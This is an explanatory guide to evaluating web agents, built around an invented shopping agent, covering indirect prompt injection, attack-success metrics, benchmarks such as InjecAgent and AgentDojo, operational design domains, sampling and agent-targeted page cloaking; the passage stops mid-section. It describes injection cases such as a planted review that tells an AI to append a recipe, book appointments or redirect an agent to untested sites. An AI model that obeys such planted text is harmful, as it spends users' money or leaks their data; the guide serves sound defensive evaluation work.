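# Evaluating AI Agents on the Open Web When Third Parties Control the Content

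## What web agents do and how third-party content can mislead them

A web agent is a language model that completes tasks for a user by observing web pages and acting on them through clicks, typing or calls to software tools. People use web agents to compare products, fill in forms, book travel and pay for things. Much of what an agent reads comes from parties other than its user and developer, such as shops, advertisers, reviewers and forum members, and some of them may want the agent to do something its user never asked for. Evaluating a web agent means estimating how often it completes its users' tasks and how often third-party text leads it to pursue other goals.

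The example throughout is an invented shopping agent that searches the web for products, reads reviews, logs in to shops with its user's accounts and may spend up to 100 dollars on a task.

### One task, step by step

Suppose the user asks for a quiet electric kettle costing less than 50 dollars, with home delivery. The language model cannot open a browser by itself, so it depends on a harness, the software that supplies it with page contents, tools, memory and instructions. The harness sends the model the user's request, the developer's instructions and a list of permitted actions. The model replies with an action, in this case a web search. The harness runs the search and returns the results page. The model then picks a link, the harness opens it, and the exchange continues through the product page, reviews, login form, basket and payment.

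OpenAI's developer guide to computer use shows the individual actions in a task that includes typing "penguin" into a search box. The model requests a click at a point 405 pixels across and 157 down, then the typing. The developer's software performs both actions, takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the loop runs until the model stops requesting actions. A status of "completed" on the model's request means only that the model has finished writing the request, and the click has yet to happen. For the same reason, the guide tells developers to check the actual outcome and not to rely on the model's final answer, which is good advice for evaluators too.

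Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, a study of shopping agents, write the loop in symbols. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and chooses an action *a*ₜ on the basis of the whole history so far:

*h*ₜ = {*x*, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ},  *a*ₜ = A(*h*ₜ)

Here *x* is the user's task and A is the agent. The history matters because a review the agent read at step three is still in its input when it pays at step nine, unless the harness has trimmed the history.

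Harnesses differ in how they present a web page to the model. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) classifies web agents on this basis. OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use versions of Claude and Gemini work mainly from screenshots. Browser Use, an open-source framework, works from the page's underlying code. The browsing component of Microsoft's AutoGen works from the accessibility tree, a compact outline of headings, links, buttons and form fields. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows an old Wikipedia home page in all three forms: nested tags, a numbered list of links, and a picture. Some harnesses combine forms, such as page code with a matching screenshot (*Atomicity for Agents*, 2026).

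The form of the observation determines which text reaches the model and when. If the kettle's "buy" button sits below the visible part of the page, an agent that works from screenshots has to scroll before it can click, whereas an agent that reads page code may have the button in its input from the start. An agent that reads page code may also receive text that no human visitor would notice, such as white letters on a white background. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found that most instructions planted for AI systems on the public web are invisible to people. An evaluator who inspects the kettle page in an ordinary browser may therefore miss the text that changed the agent's behaviour, so the evaluator needs a record of what the agent observed.

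### Why a stranger's text can work as an instruction

At every step the harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, the pages so far and the model's own earlier output into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model then predicts the next token. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with a database flaw that attackers once exploited by typing commands into web forms. Engineers fixed the underlying flaw with queries that keep a visitor's input separate from the command. Language models have no such separation. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". He concludes that the weakness may never go away entirely, and that designers should limit the damage a misled model can do.

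Developers usually label the parts of the sequence with markers that separate their own instructions, the user's messages and the output of tools, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes. Web pages arrive as tool output, which the model should treat as information, not as instructions. To test whether models follow the labels, Ye and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical text under different labels. The probes then classified text written in the style of a user's message as user text even when it carried the tool label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where this confusion was weakest to 70 percent where it was strongest. The association is strong, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement on commercial models whose internals they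 cannot access.

Ye and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why a model might resist a planted instruction. It may recognize the text as page content, in which case the wording hardly matters. Or it may match the text to attacks from its training, in which case an attack with new wording can succeed. A test that reuses well-known attack texts cannot show which reason applies.

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction placed in third-party content so that an agent reading it follows it instead of the user's instructions. Suppose a reviewer of the kettle writes two sentences about how fast it boils, then asks any AI assistant reading the page to end its report with a recipe for lentil soup. If the user receives an order confirmation and a soup recipe, the injection has worked. It is "indirect" because the reviewer never had access to the agent and only left text where the agent was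 likely to find it. This request is harmless, but the reviewer could have used the same method to seek the user's home address.

An agent that ignored every instruction on a web page would be useless, because pages are full of legitimate ones, such as to choose a size or enter a postcode to see the delivery cost. OpenAI's rule is that text on a page cannot grant permission or override what the user asked for. This settles the easy cases, but it is less clear what the agent should do with a notice that the kettle is out of stock and that customers should order the newer model. The notice may be honest advice or a sales trick.

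Text can also mislead an agent without containing an instruction. A fake five-star review can persuade an agent to buy a bad kettle, much as it could persuade a person. Wang and colleagues point out that a planted review may lead the agent to a product the user is happy with, while competing sellers lose the sale and the shop's rankings become less trustworthy. Whether this counts as an attack depends on whose interests the evaluator set out to measure.

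Anthropic, in a post accompanying its Claude Opus 4.5 model, says browsing makes the problem worse than it is for other agents. Misleading text can be put in very many places, including advertisements and embedded documents, and a misled browser agent can take many kinds of action. Both reasons apply to the shopping agent, which also has a spending allowance. OpenAI's *Computer use*, an earlier edition of the developer guide, recommends asking the user immediately before any financial transaction. A user who lets an agent spend up to 100 dollars under a standing permission gives up part of that protection for convenience.

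### The basic measures

An evaluator starts with a test distribution, which is the set of tasks, sites and conditions that test cases are drawn from, and the weight given to each. For the shopping agent, it might be 70 percent household goods and 30 percent clothing, spread over twenty named shops. A scenario is one combination of user task, environment and attacker goal, such as the kettle order, a copy of one shop, and a reviewer's goal of getting the soup recipe into the report. An attempt is one run of the agent through a scenario with one version of the planted text. An attacker can rewrite the text and try again, so one scenario may include many attempts.

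Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 40 shopping tasks with no attack present, and the agent completes 34 of them, or 85 percent. This share of completed user tasks is its benign utility. The evaluator then pairs each task with five attacker goals, which makes 200 scenarios, and runs ten attempts at each. The agent still completes the user's order in 1,500 of these 2,000 runs, so its utility under attack, the same share measured with an attack present, is 75 percent.

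An attack success rate can measure the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If the attacker's goal comes about in 60 of the 2,000 runs, the rate is 3 percent of attempts. If those 60 successes fall in 30 different scenarios, the rate is 15 percent of scenarios. Readers learn little from a reported rate unless they know which one it is. Published rates are also hard to compare. Anthropic's own test of Claude Opus 4.5 with its safeguards on gave 1.4 percent, and one of Wang and colleagues' shopping set-ups gave 69 percent, but the two tests used different attackers, agents and counting rules.

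The utility figures are needed alongside the attack success rate because an agent can get a rate of zero by refusing every task. Utility under attack can also mislead. If an agent buys the right kettle but also sends the user's address to a stranger, the plain definition counts the run as a completed task. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), whose three measures are the model for those above, uses a stricter version that counts a run only if the agent solves the user's task without any side effect that the attacker wanted.

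### From demonstrations to test suites

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the typical case was a user trying to get round a chatbot's instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user writes the prompt, and demonstrated it on working products. For example, instructions on a web page affected the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser even when the user could not see them. The researchers also complained that companies were connecting models to other software faster than anyone was evaluating the safety of the result. Their evidence consisted of demonstrations, which show that an attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

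In *InjecAgent*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) built what they call the first benchmark for testing whether tool-using agents follow instructions planted in third-party content. They paired each of 17 user cases with each of 62 attacker cases, giving 1,054 test cases. In one, a user asks about a dentist's reviews, and a planted review tries to make the agent book an appointment. The test assumes that the agent has already fetched the reviews correctly, gives it the reply with the instruction inside, and records what it does next. An agent built on GPT-4 with a standard prompting method followed the planted instruction in 24 percent of cases. About 30 percent of the first-draft attacker instructions had to be rewritten by hand because they lacked details needed to carry them out. Those attacks would have failed even if the agent had tried to follow them, a problem evaluators still run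 into.

AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, tested agents on whole tasks instead of single steps. It simulated four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The agent makes up to 18 tool calls, and its actions change stored emails, bookings and balances. The benchmark paired 97 user tasks with attacker goals from the same setting, for 629 cases in all. Short programs then checked the final state, such as whether money had been transferred or an email sent. AgentDojo did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

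Two of their 2024 findings apply directly to the shopping agent. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task just as they failed at the user's. Limiting the agent to the tools its task required, a simple safeguard, cut attack success to 7.5 percent, but it did not help in the 17 percent of cases where those tools were also enough for the attack. Shopping is such a case, because the agent can use the same purchasing tool to buy the wrong kettle.

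Researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) applies it to 13 models, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it now has over 900 combinations. Newer suites are closer to the open web. AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) uses to test a safeguard, adds shopping tasks and includes third-party instructions that the agent should follow. Wang and colleagues run their agents in a working replica of an online shop and plant text only where a real reviewer or seller could put it.

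### What the evaluator has to settle

All these suites are closed environments whose makers chose every page. Someone testing the shopping agent for use on the open web needs to answer three questions before any percentage means much.

The average success rate of attacks in a test depends heavily on which situations the evaluator includes and how many of each. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 92 percent of the time in the Slack setting, where outsiders controlled much of what the agent read, but attacks with one two-part goal in the travel setting never succeeded.

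In those situations, the evaluator may be unable to repeat a run or see the page the agent saw. Prices and stock change between runs, and the model may make a different choice even when the page is the same. A shop may also show software different content from what it shows people. Kang and colleagues used network traffic and behaviour on the page to distinguish six web agents from one another and from human visitors with 100 percent accuracy. A site that can do this can serve one version of the kettle page to the agent and another to the evaluator's browser.

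When a test suite includes a hostile review, the researchers wrote it and know where it is. On the open web, the evaluator is dealing with reviews by strangers, any of whom may have a financial interest in the sale and may edit their reviews once they notice how shopping agents respond to them.

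## Stating the claim and setting the bounds of the test

An evaluator has to decide what claim a test should support before choosing its sites and tasks. "The shopping agent works 85 percent of the time" is too vague because it doesn't specify the shops, the tasks or the version of the agent. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide the case for trusting a system into a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why behaviour in tests should carry over to real use. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, they concluded that AI agents weaken the argument in particular. A team can run thousands of shopping tasks, record them all correctly and still have little reason to expect similar results from the tasks users bring next month.

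### What a score is a claim about

In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of two language models that score 62 and 58 on the same agent benchmark. The claim this gap supports depends on the set-up. If both models ran inside the same harness, the gap supports a claim about the models. If each ran inside a harness tuned for it, the gap supports a claim about two complete agents, and nobody can tell how much of it comes from the models. An evaluator can also test robustness by changing the surroundings of one model or agent to see whether its score holds up. Zhu and colleagues ask evaluators to declare in advance which components are under test, and whether everything else stays fixed or varies over an announced list.

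In a comparison of models, nearly everything except the model has to stay fixed: prompts, planning routines, memory, tool descriptions, the software that turns the model's output into clicks, the web pages, the scoring and the step limit. The same open model can also produce different text under different serving software, and in a long task a small early difference can lead to a different click and a different page. A harness that trims the history may discard a shop's delivery terms just before one of the models needs them. Even a careful comparison shows only that one model did better than the other in this harness. If developers built the harness around one of the two models, the test may mostly measure how well the other model fits the harness.

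In a comparison of complete agents, the harness is part of the product, so each developer may choose the prompts, the memory and whether the model sees screenshots or page code. The evaluator fixes the tasks, the access to sites, the scoring rules and the limits on time and money. Someone buying a shopping agent needs this kind of test, but a developer choosing a model to put inside an existing agent needs a comparison of models.

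To test a robustness claim, the evaluator keeps the agent the same and varies the conditions around it, such as the season, the layout of the shops or the presence of a planted review. The result is a range of scores over the listed conditions. The agent's own prompt cannot be one of them, because rewording it produces a different agent.

The choice of claim affects how to score even a single run. For example, the model provider's content filter might reject a request to buy a kitchen knife before the model has produced anything. An evaluator comparing models should log the rejection separately, since it is not evidence of what the model can do, but an evaluator comparing agents should count it as a failure, because the agent did not buy the knife.

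Robustness to attack fits this scheme less well. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that no finite set of changes can establish robustness in every setting, and that extending their argument to safety tests needs more work. If an agent resists all fifty reviews that an evaluator planted, the evaluator can fairly claim only that it resisted those fifty, because a hostile reviewer can always write another.

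### The operational design domain

Any claim the evaluator makes needs bounds. Engineers of automated vehicles call theirs the operational design domain, the conditions in which they designed the system to work. The British standards body BSI's vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from the vehicle engineering standard SAE J3016. The definition covers limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Engineers might approve a car for motorways in clear weather and still have no evidence of how it performs on city streets or in snow.

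*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that the international standard ISO 34503 requires no such description for a "Level 5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere, because its domain has no limits. A web agent that can open any page is somewhat like a Level 5 car. Nobody can test it on every page, though, so a claim about it needs limits even if the product has none. The standard uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the conditions a vehicle will have to face, whether or not it can handle them. For the shopping agent, the difference between the two domains is whatever users will ask for that its developers did not prepare it to do.

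Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the idea from cars to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argued that assessors could not evaluate the risks of general-purpose models because they had never set bounds on the uses they were assessing. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has since applied the term to any AI-based system, according to Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*.

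Several proposals of 2026 extend the idea to agents, which raise a question that cars mostly do not: what the system may do, as well as where. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) write the scope of a claim as

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

Here *D* is one deployed agent, including its model version, harness, tools and passwords. *T* is how much the agent does without a person, *O* is its operational design domain, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and *C* is the set of controls around it. Each entry implies a test that the agent could fail. For example, a bank may declare that a person approves every important action. If the log shows that the person approves everything immediately, Hsu and colleagues would reclassify the agent as more autonomous than the bank declared.

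Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, combine permissions, subject areas, safety rules, regulations and the level of autonomy into one "operational envelope". A run complies only if every step stays inside the envelope, so an agent sent to buy a kettle does not comply if it pays a stranger at step seven, even if the kettle arrives. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agent safety, similarly argues that once an agent operates outside its certified conditions, none of the guarantees that depend on them hold.

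There is little evidence yet on how well any of this works. Hsu and colleagues circulated their scheme as a working draft, and they leave the adequacy of cybersecurity to other frameworks, which is a large omission for a web agent. Tuan and Sanyal ran a pilot that generated test scenarios from a formal description of an industry's rules. These scenarios covered 48 percent of the legal requirements on their list, against 33 percent for scenarios built around imagined customers. Their method's lead over prompting a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction. It also left more than half of the requirements untested, which suggests that defining a domain well does not guarantee good coverage of it.

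### Writing one for the shopping agent

The table gives a domain for the invented shopping agent. Its last column separates limits that software enforces from limits that exist only as instructions to the model.

| Condition | Entry | What keeps the agent within it |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Six large retailers and fourteen small shops, all named | Instructions only; the agent can open any link |
| Tasks | Compare and buy one household item or piece of clothing | Instructions only |
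| Languages | Requests and pages in English | Instructions only |
| Logins | The user's existing accounts at the twenty shops | The harness holds passwords for those shops and no others |
| Permissions | Read pages, fill a basket, pay; no changes to account settings | The harness blocks the settings pages |
| Spending | 100 dollars per task, including delivery | The payment card refuses larger sums |
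| Length of task | At most 40 actions | The harness stops the run |
| Dates | Tests in January 2027; the claim expires on 30 April | A named employee withdraws the claim |

These entries make the loose claim specific enough for a test to contradict. The claim is now that, until 30 April 2027, this version of the agent completes at least 80 percent of such purchases at the twenty shops, weighted by expected use.

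The language entry matters because an agent can make errors in one language that a test in another would miss. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers against a sanctions list. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a wrongly configured rule dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese names. A shopping agent could fail in a similar way on addresses, and a test with only English names would not reveal it.

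A model update could change the agent's behaviour the day after the test, so the claim needs more than an expiry date. Hsu and colleagues therefore attach a list of changes that cancel a claim or require a partial retest, such as a new model, a new kind of action or the removal of a control. For the shopping agent, the list should include a redesign of any large retailer's checkout. When the test itself changes, Zhu and colleagues recommend running some of the same agents on both versions, so that the effect of the new test is not mistaken for a change in the agents.

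An evaluator should also test just outside the domain. Hsu and colleagues expect an agent to recognize when a request or page lies beyond its limits, and then stop, refuse or ask for help. Tuan and Sanyal generate cases on both sides of any numerical limit. For a $100 allowance, that means orders of $99.99 and $100.01, and perhaps a $96 kettle whose $6 delivery charge appears only on the last page.

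### Drawing cases from the domain

The usual method is stratified sampling. The evaluator divides the domain into groups, called strata, whose members should be similarly difficult for the agent, draws cases from each group, and weights each group's result by its share of expected use. For the shopping agent, the obvious strata are large retailers and small shops.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows why the weights matter with an image classifier that recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report 94 percent accuracy, while another who tests the same classifier on 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86 percent. With Germany's mix of about four cats for every three dogs, the figure is 90.7 percent.

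Knowing when to stop dividing is harder. Wiesbrock recommends continuing until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each group, but admits that evaluators can rarely do this fully. Suppose the agent succeeds at 75 percent of tasks in small shops. Its success rate could be 90 percent at shops with a standard checkout page and 50 percent at shops with a custom one. If more users then turn to shops with custom checkouts, the average will fall even though the agent has not changed. The evaluator should split the group by checkout type if the budget allows.

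A test can weight cases by use or cover a list of conditions. A coverage test includes every listed condition, or every pair of conditions, at least once, such as a login with a pop-up window or an out-of-stock item with a discount code. It finds faults well, but its raw average is a poor measure of everyday performance because the test overrepresents rare conditions. Wiesbrock makes this criticism of combinatorial testing, which chooses cases for the combinations they cover. Sampling by use can include too few cases of a rare condition. A condition that occurs in 1 percent of tasks will supply about two cases in a test of 200, too few to reveal much about it even if failures there are serious.

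An evaluator should use a weighted sample to estimate the success rate and coverage cases to find faults, and should keep the two sets of results separate. Some faults should block release whatever the average success rate. Hsu and colleagues call such requirements "floors", and under their scheme an agent that fails a safety floor gets no profile, however well it does its ordinary work.

A developer with an earlier version of the product can take the weights from its logs, while the developer of a new product has to guess them. Christensen and colleagues argue that domains written by experts tend to be incomplete, because it is hard to foresee how conditions combine, and they build the domain from recorded data after the fact. Their method needs conditions that can be measured on a continuous scale, such as an aircraft's altitude, so it does not transfer easily to shops and permissions.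 The general advice to compare the written domain with what users actually ask for still applies. Logs have their own bias, though, because people soon stop asking an agent for things it does badly.

Developers often tune an agent on particular sites, and its results there may overstate its ability, so evaluators should hold some sites back. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an older data set, Mind2Web, that emphasizes performance on unfamiliar websites and draws its 2,000 tasks from 137 real ones. If the developers worked with twelve of the twenty shops, the evaluator should report results on the other eight separately. Results on the familiar shops still count towards a claim about these twenty, because users will shop there too. A claim about small shops in general would need a random sample from a much longer list, with none of the chosen shops known to the developers.

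Evaluators should also record exclusions. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks at small shops and completes 75, and ten of the failures occur because the shop blocked it as a robot. An evaluator who drops those ten as technical problems will report 75 out of 90, or 83 percent. But if the claim is about what users can expect, the blocked tasks count as failures. Some exclusions may be justified, such as when a shop closes down during the test, but the evaluator should write the exclusion rule before seeing the results and publish how many tasks it removed from each group.

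### What untested traffic does to the result

Suppose the evaluator now has results for both groups. Large retailers carry 70 percent of expected tasks, and the agent completes 90 percent of those it attempts there. Small shops carry 25 percent, with 75 percent success. The remaining 5 percent of tasks will take the agent to sites outside the twenty, such as second-hand marketplaces, and nobody has tested it on those. If *u* is the unknown success rate on the untested sites, then

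overall success = 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.05 × *u* = 0.8175 + 0.05*u*

Since *u* is between 0 and 1, overall success is between 81.75 and 86.75 percent. The range is as wide as the untested share, so narrowing it requires testing more of the traffic or making a defensible assumption about *u*.

A plain average of 90 and 75 would give 82.5 percent, but it would weight small shops as if they were as busy as large retailers. Dropping the untested sites and dividing 81.75 by 0.95 would give 86.05 percent, which is correct for the twenty shops. Applying that figure to everything users will ask assumes that the agent does as well on second-hand marketplaces as on the sites its developers had in mind, which seems optimistic.

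The range assumes that 90 and 75 percent are exact, although both come from samples and will vary between runs. It also assumes that the traffic shares are known. If small shops carry 35 percent of tasks and large retailers 60, the range becomes 80.25 to 85.25 percent. The reasoning is still sound for ordinary failures, because a site with 5 percent of the tasks can cause failures in at most 5 percent of all tasks.

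### Why the bound fails for attacks

The same sum seems to work for attacks. If attackers reach their goal in 1 percent of tasks at large retailers and 2 percent at small shops, the tested sites contribute 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.2 percentage points. The untested sites add between 0 and 5, so the overall rate appears to lie between 1.2 and 6.2 percent.

This calculation assumes that the 5 percent stays at 5 percent. Users' habits do not change in order to hurt the agent, but an attacker can change where the agent goes. A seller could post reviews at the large retailers that recommend a detailed product comparison on another website. Following that link would not have counted as a successful attack in the evaluator's test, since nothing bad had happened yet. If one in five of the tasks at large retailers now leads to the outside site, the untested share rises from 5 to 19 percent. The possible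 attack rate becomes

0.56 × 1% + 0.25 × 2% + 0.19 × (0 to 100%) = about 1 to 20%

and the attacker can push the upper figure further by posting more reviews. The original 5 percent described what users wanted from the agent, and it puts no ceiling on what an attacker can arrange.

The size of the harm also varies between tasks. In 1,000 tasks at the original traffic shares, there would be 12 successful attacks on the tested sites. If each tricks the user into overpaying by 10 dollars, the total loss is 120 dollars. On the untested sites, users could lose the full 100-dollar allowance in each of the 50 tasks, or 5,000 dollars in total. Those sites would then account for 98 percent of the loss with only 5 percent of the traffic, even before the attacker redirected anyone. A stolen password could lead to a larger loss, and the victim might not discover it until long after the task ended.

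Richard and colleagues point out that agents choose their sources while they run, so changing one test condition can also change which pages the agent sees. This can happen even without an attacker. If a tester plants a bad review, for example, the agent may look for reviews elsewhere, and the runs with and without the planted review then differ in more than that text.

### Bounding what the agent can do

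Borrowing the idea of a domain from driving faces a deeper objection. Richard and colleagues observe that engineers can state a road vehicle's domain fairly well in advance in terms of weather, road type and speed, but that military command is harder to describe this way because it takes place in contested conditions with an adversary present. The open web has a milder form of the same problem. An evaluator can name twenty shops but cannot list what strangers will write on their pages next week. Unlike the weather, a dishonest seller may well react to the agent, changing tactics when a new version ignores the old ones.

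I think the objection succeeds against any attempt to bound content.

It has much less force against limits on actions, because software can enforce those whatever a page contains. Richard and colleagues themselves recommend placing a checker between the model's output and the tool to block forbidden actions. Hsu and colleagues also prefer making an action unavailable in software to prohibiting it by policy.

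Such limits are simplest for agents with narrow jobs. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of an airline's support agent whose only tools look up tickets, make refunds and handle other reservation tasks. A web agent is harder to confine because its main tool may be a mouse click, which can open a review or confirm a payment. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, notes that such a tool lets an agent do a wide range of computer tasks. The shopping agent's developers therefore also need limits outside the browser, such as the payment card's limit of 100 dollars per task.

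With that card, 1,000 tasks can lose at most 100,000 dollars in payments, no matter what someone writes in a review. If the card also refuses every seller except the twenty named shops, the agent cannot use it to pay any other site, so its unknown behaviour on untested sites no longer affects that part of the calculation. A daily limit would also help, since a per-task cap does not limit the total loss when an attacker can trigger many tasks.

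The evaluator still has to check that the limits are enforced. Hsu and colleagues expect tests to find controls that were documented but never switched on, and passwords that allow more than the policy does. For the card, a short script can try to pay 101 dollars and to pay an unlisted shop. The claim is that such payments never go through, so a single successful payment refutes it and the evaluator doesn't need to calculate an average.

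Enforcement helps less when an attack needs only the tools that the user's own task requires, as in some of the AgentDojo cases. Richard and colleagues note that a goal stated in ordinary language is less specific than a property one can prove, and "buy a good kettle" is an example. A spending limit also doesn't protect the user's address, which the agent could type into a form on any page it can open. The developers could block every site outside the twenty shops, but the agent would then lose the independent reviews and cheaper sellers that made searching the open web worthwhile. Strangers would also still be writing reviews on the remaining shops.

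## Sorting out what is hidden, random and unknown on the web

Suppose the shopping agent buys the right kettle on Monday and fails at the same task on Tuesday. The shop may have sold its last kettle overnight, the checkout page may have failed to load, or the language model may have picked a different link. The evaluator has to tell these causes apart, because repeating the task helps with some and wastes money on others.

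### The formal model

Researchers usually describe web tasks as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a mathematical model of someone acting step by step in a world they can see only in part. *AMBER* (2026), a paper on training web agents for long tasks, gives a version that, without one term needed only for training, reads

*M* = (*S*, *A*, *P*, Ω, *O*, *R*)

*S* is the set of possible states. A state includes everything that affects what can happen next: the page in the browser, the contents of the basket, the shop's stock and its record of orders. *WILBUR* (2024), which describes a web agent, counts the site's backend (the software and records on its servers) as part of the state and notes that the agent has no access to it. *A*, which stood for the agent in an earlier formula, is here the set of actions, such as clicking, typing and scrolling.

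*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. Clicking "buy" usually leads to a recorded order, but sometimes the connection drops first. Ω is the set of possible observations, and *O* gives the probability of each one in a given state. For the same state of the kettle order, one harness may give the agent a screenshot and another the page code. *R* is the reward, which is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The success rate is the average reward over many runs.

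"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This holds for the full state but not for what the agent sees. A screenshot of the kettle page can look the same whether the basket is empty or already holds a kettle, but clicking "add" has a different result in each case. The agent therefore needs its history to tell which state it is in.

Researchers disagree about which parts of the model should be random. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) treats both transitions and observations as random, whereas *TimeWarp* treats transitions as deterministic, which is reasonable for stored versions of websites. On a real shopping site, another customer may buy the last kettle between two of the agent's clicks. The agent cannot see that customer, so the change looks random.

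The standard model has one observer, the agent, but a test also has an evaluator. The evaluator may have the page code, the network log and the card statement, none of which the agent sees, but may lack the exact page the agent received. Each property of the web therefore needs to be classified as hidden, random or unknown separately for the agent and the evaluator.

### Sorting the properties

In the table, a fact is "hidden" if it is already settled but the observer cannot see it, "random" if it varies between runs with a fairly stable frequency, and "unknown" if the observer has no good basis for giving it a frequency.

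| Property | For the agent | For the evaluator | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server state, such as whether the shop recorded the order | Hidden behind the confirmation page | Hidden on a real shop, visible on a copy the evaluator runs | Read the database, or check the order history and card statement |
| Stock | Hidden, apart from what the page displays | Hidden on a real shop, apart from what the page displays | Check the product page just before and after the run |
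| Content off screen | Hidden until the agent scrolls | Visible in saved page code | Save the whole page at every step |
| Link destinations absent from a screenshot | Hidden until the agent clicks | Visible in saved page code | Log the address behind each link |
| Pages served differently to agents | Hidden, since the agent sees one version | Hidden without a second copy for comparison | Fetch the page as an agent and as an ordinary browser |
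| Advertisements | Random | Random | Repeat runs and log the advertisements |
| Interface experiments | Random, and the agent sees one version | Random between accounts | Repeat with fresh accounts |
| Load failures | Random, and easy to mistake for an empty page | Random, but identifiable in the network log | Repeat runs, or cause failures on purpose |
| The model's own sampling | Random | Random | Repeat runs |
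| Rules of an unseen site | Unknown until the agent meets them | Unknown until the site enters the test | Test more sites |
| Future redesigns | Unknown | Unknown | Retest, and let old claims expire |

Link destinations show why the two columns differ. An agent that works from screenshots sees a button saying "compare prices" but not the address behind it, while the evaluator can read the address in the page code. At least one benchmark of visual injection attacks exploits the agent's inability to see the address.

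The category some properties belong to can depend on the design of the test. Shops run experiments that show different customers different versions of the checkout. If the shop assigns versions by account, ten runs from one account will all get the same version, and their average won't measure how the agent performs on the others. Location can have a similar effect. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, audited a set of 643 tasks on real websites and found that sites changed their layout, language or cookie notices according to the visitor's country. Many published tests did not report where their agents ran. An evaluator can fix the location, or vary it deliberately, instead of treating its effect as noise.

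### Making hidden state visible

The most thorough way to reveal hidden state is to build the website. For *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten sites with 1,800 tasks and recorded the underlying state while agents used the ordinary interface. Their log includes which products the agent opened and which facts about them had appeared on its screen. Some tasks include decoys with the same title, price and category as the right product but a different seller or delivery policy. The seller and delivery policy appear only on each product's own page.

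With the log, a developer can distinguish failures that look the same in the final score. Two small models, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, completed 37 and 34 percent of tasks. UI-TARS found the right item in 49 percent of tasks and completed the job in 74 percent of those cases, while GUI-Owl's figures were 43 and 79 percent. The developer would need to improve final actions in UI-TARS and searching in GUI-Owl.

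An evaluator cannot put such a log inside someone else's shop, so on live sites the record has to come from the browser. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on real websites with browser software that retries failed page loads and records whether the site or the model caused a failure. Zhu and colleagues point out that without such records, a wrong answer is weak evidence against the model, because live search results may have differed between runs even with the same search tool.

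Yang and colleagues also send the agent a short message after each action, for example that the text in a field does not match what the agent typed. These messages help the agent but change the harness under test, so extra instrumentation should write to the evaluator's log without changing the agent's input.

### Pages that differ for agents

Every request for a web page carries a short text naming the software that sent it. ChatGPT's page fetcher, for example, uses the name "ChatGPT-User". *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) tested whether sites respond differently to such names. In October 2026, the researchers requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under the names of AI agents, other bots and the Chrome browser, keeping the rest of the request the same.

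The main difficulty is that pages change between any two visits. A simple comparison of one Chrome copy with one agent copy flagged 7.7 to 8.9 percent of sites for the AI names, but comparing two Chrome copies also flagged 7.2 percent. The researchers therefore fetched each page as Chrome before and after the other requests and subtracted the ordinary variation:

Δ = min{*d*(*c*₁, *g*), *d*(*c*₂, *g*)} − *d*(*c*₁, *c*₂)

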